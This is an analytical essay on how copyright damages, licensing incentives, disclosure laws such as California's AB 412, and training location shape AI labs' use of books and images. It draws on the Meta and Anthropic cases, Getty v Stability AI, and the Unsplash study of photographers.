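| Price of a licence | Award equal to that price | Award of $750 | Award of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.50 | $225 | $9,000 |
| $300 | $90 | $225 | $9,000 |
| $5,000 | $1,500 | $225 | $9,000 |

The expected cost to a lab of a $750 award is 45 times the price of a $5 licence, but the award is too small to deter copying a book that would cost $300 to license. In every row of the table, a $30,000 award is more than deterrence requires. Excessive awards may lead a lab to leave out works it could lawfully use, or to pay to settle weak claims. The *Bartz* settlement came to about $3,000 for each eligible book, or about $214 for each of the 7 million files that Anthropic downloaded.

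### The same argument in patent law

A federal appeals court warned of this problem in the patent case *Panduit v. Stahlin* (1978). It said an infringer who expects to pay only the normal royalty is in a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose" position. Critics call the strategy of infringing instead of licensing "efficient infringement." The main remedy is courts' power to triple damages, which the Supreme Court made easier to use against deliberate infringers in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016).

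Mark Lemley and the economist Carl Shapiro argued in 2007 that patent owners often get too much, mainly because of hold-up and royalty stacking. With stacking, if a device earns $20 and thirty owners each convince a separate jury that their patent is worth $1 of it, the maker owes $30. The maker would do better to drop the device, or to ignore the patents and hope that few owners sue. Lemley wrote a year later that many technology companies ignore patents, and that some tell their engineers not to read them because knowing about a patent can help prove wilful infringement.

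Other economists doubt that stacking is common. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine found in 2015 that prices had fallen unusually fast for products that rely heavily on patents in technical standards, which is hard to reconcile with excessive royalties adding up. Patent owners also complain of hold-out, where a user refuses every license offer until it loses in court.

In one respect, the argument for tougher damages is stronger for training data than for patents, because labs copied books on purpose and there is little danger of punishing them for an accident. Christopher Cotropia and Lemley found that only about one patent complaint in ten alleged copying, since most defendants had developed their products independently. Labs can still say they believed the copying was lawful, and two judges have agreed with them about training.

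Stacking is a more serious concern. In the earlier example, 200,000 books added $100 million to a lab's profit, but the lab would owe $150 million if every owner won the $750 minimum.

### Why Meta stopped negotiating

In early 2023 Meta was looking into licences for fiction, textbooks, images and video, according to a deposition by Sy Choudhury, who worked on its AI partnerships. *Meta Reached Out To Publishers To License Books But Gave Up* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that Meta then "paused" the effort. Publishers Weekly adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved the use of unlicensed books after the talks stalled that spring.

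Meta blames the difficulty of getting the rights, which most publishers didn't hold. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely accepts this in his order, and adds that publishers who did hold the rights had them only for certain regions.

*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives a different account. According to the filing, Meta first downloaded books from LibGen to test whether they improved its models enough to be worth licensing, and planned to license them if they did. Meta signed a preliminary agreement with one publisher, but decided to "backpedal" from it after approving LibGen for its commercial models. An employee's warning that a single licence would weaken the fair use defence also supports this account.

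Both explanations may be true. The trouble over rights explains why the talks were slow, but not why Meta would back out of an agreement it had already signed. However, the lawyers chose the messages that helped their case, and one employee's remark is not a company decision.

The remark makes financial sense if licences count as evidence against fair use. Suppose a lab would owe $60 million for 200,000 books if it lost in court, and it puts the chance of losing at 40 per cent. A publisher offers it a licence for $500,000. If signing would raise the chance of losing to 45 per cent, it would add $3 million to the lab's expected bill. The lab would refuse the deal even if the licensed books were worth $2 million to it.

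Under Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings, lost training fees don't count as harm. A lab can therefore sign a licence without weakening its fair use defence, but it also has less reason to buy one. Labs that still pay do so mainly for things that fair use doesn't provide, such as fresh news, clean files or the end of a lawsuit.

Fair use also gives labs a reason to stop their models from reproducing passages from books, because plaintiffs use those passages as evidence of harm. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* notes that Meta gave its models further training to prevent this, and Anthropic filters Claude's output. These measures protect authors from copied output but don't provide payment for training.

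The authors' lawyers argue that licences appear once courts rule out copying for free. They cite the music-sharing service Napster. After it closed in 2001, record companies licensed online services and Apple sold songs for 99 cents. The example supports their argument, although Apple's shop didn't open until 2003 and people went on sharing music illegally in the meantime.

### Bought, commissioned and synthetic text

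Anthropic changed how it got books before any court had ruled on training. According to Judge Alsup's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully. The company later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated copies, for legal reasons, and in 2024 it began to buy and scan printed books.

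This suggests that the threat of damages changes behaviour, though Anthropic changed only the practice that looked riskiest. It started buying copies from booksellers but didn't pay authors for training, and Alsup then approved that arrangement. Under his ruling, a lab has reason to buy the cheapest second-hand copy it can find.

Labs can also pay people to write new text. Contractors such as Scale AI and Surge AI hire people to write example answers, solve coding problems and grade a model's work. The lab normally gets the rights under the contract, so it doesn't need a separate licence. Labs want examples of expert work that don't exist on the web, and this is probably a bigger reason for the spending than copyright.

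Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training other models. In 2023 Microsoft researchers trained a small coding model, phi-1, partly on textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written. If licences became expensive, labs would have more reason to use synthetic data. They could also argue in court that a book was worth little to them because synthetic text was their next-best alternative.

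That argument may fail because the model that wrote the synthetic text had itself learned from copied books. If that copying was infringement, the synthetic text may not count as a lawful alternative, just as a lab can't use Ben's unlicensed encyclopaedia to lower the price of Ada's. A lab could avoid the problem by using a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text.

### Training in another country

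Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, so a lab may be able to avoid a royalty by training elsewhere. Japan has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 copyright act also allows it, including for commercial use, and owners can't override the permission by contract.

Moving training abroad can cost much less than paying the royalty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on training data, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $63 million on computing to train GPT-4. If renting chips abroad cost 20 per cent more, a lab with the same computing bill would pay an extra $12.6 million to avoid a $60 million royalty.

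A British case shows how much the location of training can matter. Getty Images, a stock-photo company, sued Stability AI in London for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted by the trial that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned that claim.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the finished model was an infringing import, because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In November 2025 the High Court rejected this, holding that a model that doesn't store the pictures is not an "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal that December. The judge who granted it said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Hogan Lovells lists the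 appeal as pending.

If Getty wins its appeal, a lab would gain much less by training abroad, because selling the model in Britain could infringe copyright no matter where the lab trained it. The Munich ruling against Suno already has a similar effect, because it covers the memorised songs in the model as well as the training in America. If Suno had trained in a country that allows such copying, it would probably have avoided only the part of the ruling about training.

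If labs owe a share of sales, as under India's proposal, they have no reason to move their training, because the royalty would be the same wherever they trained. But they would have reason to report their income from AI as something else. Meta lets people download its Llama models for free and earns most of its money from advertising, so someone would have to decide how much of its advertising income came from AI.

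### Few deals, bundled and secret

When courts set prices by comparable licences, each licence a lab signs can raise what it owes for works it used without consent. Suppose a lab would pay $5,000 each for fifty books, or $250,000 in total. If a court applied that price to 200,000 such works, the lab would owe $1 billion. The lab may therefore go without the fifty books, or ask the publisher to accept less than they are worth.

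The lab also has reason to bundle training rights with other things, such as fresh articles, technical support and the settlement of a lawsuit. If the contract doesn't price training separately, the next author's expert may be unable to work out a price, and the author could be awarded a dollar, as Rex Medical was. Low prices in early contracts also help the lab keep later awards down, so it may start with sellers who will accept little and cite those contracts against later claimants.

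Secrecy makes this easier. An author can ask for a lab's contracts only after suing it, so she has to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost without knowing what other people received. Judges also often let companies keep prices out of public filings, and the authors suing Meta had to black out the names of publishers it had negotiated with.

Sellers can use contracts strategically too. A publisher could write its preferred price per book into a settlement, as EcoFactor did with its royalty. A public register of training licences would make both tactics less useful if it listed the price of training separately.

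### Records that labs have no reason to keep

Paying each owner according to how much their data contributed requires records of what a model was trained on and tests of what each part added. Both can give plaintiffs evidence. Meta's tests of fiction on BoolQ, for example, now help authors argue that books are valuable. A lab that never ran such tests would have no results to hand over.

Anthropic told the court that it would be impractical even to estimate how many times it had copied each book, and it had taken back its spreadsheet of training mixes. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, because a defendant has to prove fair use. If the case had reached the question of a licence fee, the authors would have had to prove the price, and the same gaps would have made that harder.

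The lawyers suing Meta accuse it of removing copyright notices from books to hide where they came from, and of destroying evidence of what it shared with other users while downloading. Judge Chhabria rejected the claim about the notices, reasoning that Meta could not have been concealing infringement if its training was fair use.

US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it should expect a lawsuit, but generally not for failing to create records. A rule that presumed a lab had used a work unless its records showed otherwise would give labs a reason to keep records. The presumption would also have to cover how much each work contributed, or a lab could admit using every book and claim that each was worth nothing.

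### Who can afford permission

Many of the costs of getting permission are the same for large and small labs. If a lab spends $20 million on lawyers and negotiators before paying any owner, that is 1 per cent of a $2 billion profit but half of a $40 million one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns in *California's A.B. 412* (Techdirt, 2025) that only a few companies own large libraries or can license enough material to build a model.

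Large labs keep their advantage under fair use, because a lab that wins still has to pay for its copies and its lawyers. Ross closed before any court had ruled on its fair use defence.

Large awards can frighten off investors, so a careful start-up may never train a model. They also give a reckless start-up little reason to limit its copying, because a company with $5 million in the bank can lose only $5 million, whether it copies a thousand books or a million. Charging a share of revenue avoids both problems, as long as somebody else pays to find the owners.

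### Disclosure laws

Disclosure makes owners more likely to discover the copying. If every owner found out and sued, instead of 75 per cent of them, the lab's expected cost from a $300 award would rise from $90 to $120, the same as the price of the negotiated licence. Disclosure could therefore replace the multiplier for undiscovered copying.

Existing laws require much less detail than an author needs. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the largest collections and a list of the main websites they crawled. California requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a model. Neither law requires developers to tell a novelist whether her book is in their training data.

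California's AB 412 would have let her ask a developer whether it had trained on her work. Under the version of 11 June 2026, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, an owner would send proof of identity and her works' registration numbers, and the developer would have 30 days to search its training data and send back a list of any of those works it found. If it did not answer, she could sue for $1,000 a violation or her actual loss, whichever was greater, and each further day of delay would count as another violation. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to comply before an owner could sue. A developer that still did not respond, and was 100 days late, could owe $100,000 over a book whose licence might cost $300.

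EFF called the bill practically impossible to comply with. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and many registrations have no sample that the public can see. EFF's *Oppose letter on A.B. 412* (2026), sent to the state Senate, adds that the burden would entrench large companies, which can at least try to meet it.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the June version, in which the owner supplies the registration number, so the developer doesn't have to check every picture on the web against the register. Other parts are stronger, because the number doesn't contain the work and the owner wouldn't have to send a copy in a form suitable for training. The developer could ask for other information it reasonably needed, but it would still have to recognise cropped pictures and partial texts across all its data, and a small company would need much the same search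 tools as Google to do that.

The bill also defined a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a model for commercial use, but a programmer who adapts Llama can't search Meta's training data. The bill exempted models trained only on licensed material or on datasets that anyone can download for free, which would help some open-source projects but not that programmer.

Supporters replied that an artist's only other way to find out is to file a lawsuit, which most can't afford. The Concept Art Association, which represents illustrators and co-sponsored the bill, argued that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure owners whose work they hadn't used and make deals with the others. The best argument for the bill on price is that two parties can't negotiate over a use that one of them doesn't know about. Opponents answered that training is fair use, so the information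 wouldn't help artists. The committee pointed out that the rulings so far depend heavily on how a lab got the works and how its model affects the market for them.

The bill would have done less about missing records. The search covered datasets and other records "maintained by the developer", and the committee lists a specific duty to keep owners' requests but none to keep the training data. A lab could have shortened its search by deleting datasets after training.

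The California Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026 (*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026). This ended its chances of passing because the two-year session was almost over.

### What creators do when labs use their work

The best evidence on how creators react comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures that anyone may use for free. In August 2020 it released a dataset based on 25,000 nature photographs and let anyone use it, including to train commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not, before and after the release.

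Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who remained on it uploaded about 40 per cent fewer pictures a month. Professionals and popular photographers cut back the most, and people with several pictures in the dataset reacted almost twice as strongly as those with one. The researchers estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the flow of new pictures and, within a year, tripled the number of very similar ones.

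Other estimates are closer to 20 per cent. Peukert's welfare model for the European Parliament assumes 21.4 per cent. Peukert and colleagues cite a study of the art site DeviantArt, where contributors published 22 per cent less after the site added an image generator. That study measures something different, because the artists also faced new competition from the generator.

The Unsplash comparison is fairly convincing, since the site drew the pictures from a larger pool of similar ones in an order its staff didn't choose. But the pool contained only nature photographs its editors had already picked out, so the result may not apply to ordinary contributors. The same photographers didn't post less on Instagram, which suggests that they moved their work elsewhere rather than stopped taking pictures. A lab that can't use Instagram's pictures still loses the ones that would have gone to Unsplash.

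The study also can't show what a royalty would change. Unsplash photographers were already giving their pictures away, and none of them received money for the AI dataset, so there were no paid contributors to compare with unpaid ones. The photographers knew the site had released their work, whereas most novelists don't know which labs have used theirs. A law requiring labs to tell them might lead some to publish less online.

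Labs need new pictures and articles, but one lab gains little by paying to keep them coming. Suppose four equal labs together lose $40 million a year because photographers hold back their work, and royalties of $20 million would prevent this. The labs would be better off if they all paid, but a lab that paid the whole $20 million alone would recover only $10 million, because its rivals would train on the new pictures too. A common rate that every lab pays solves this problem for photographers who want money, but it wouldn't bring back those who left because they didn't want a machine to learn from their pictures.
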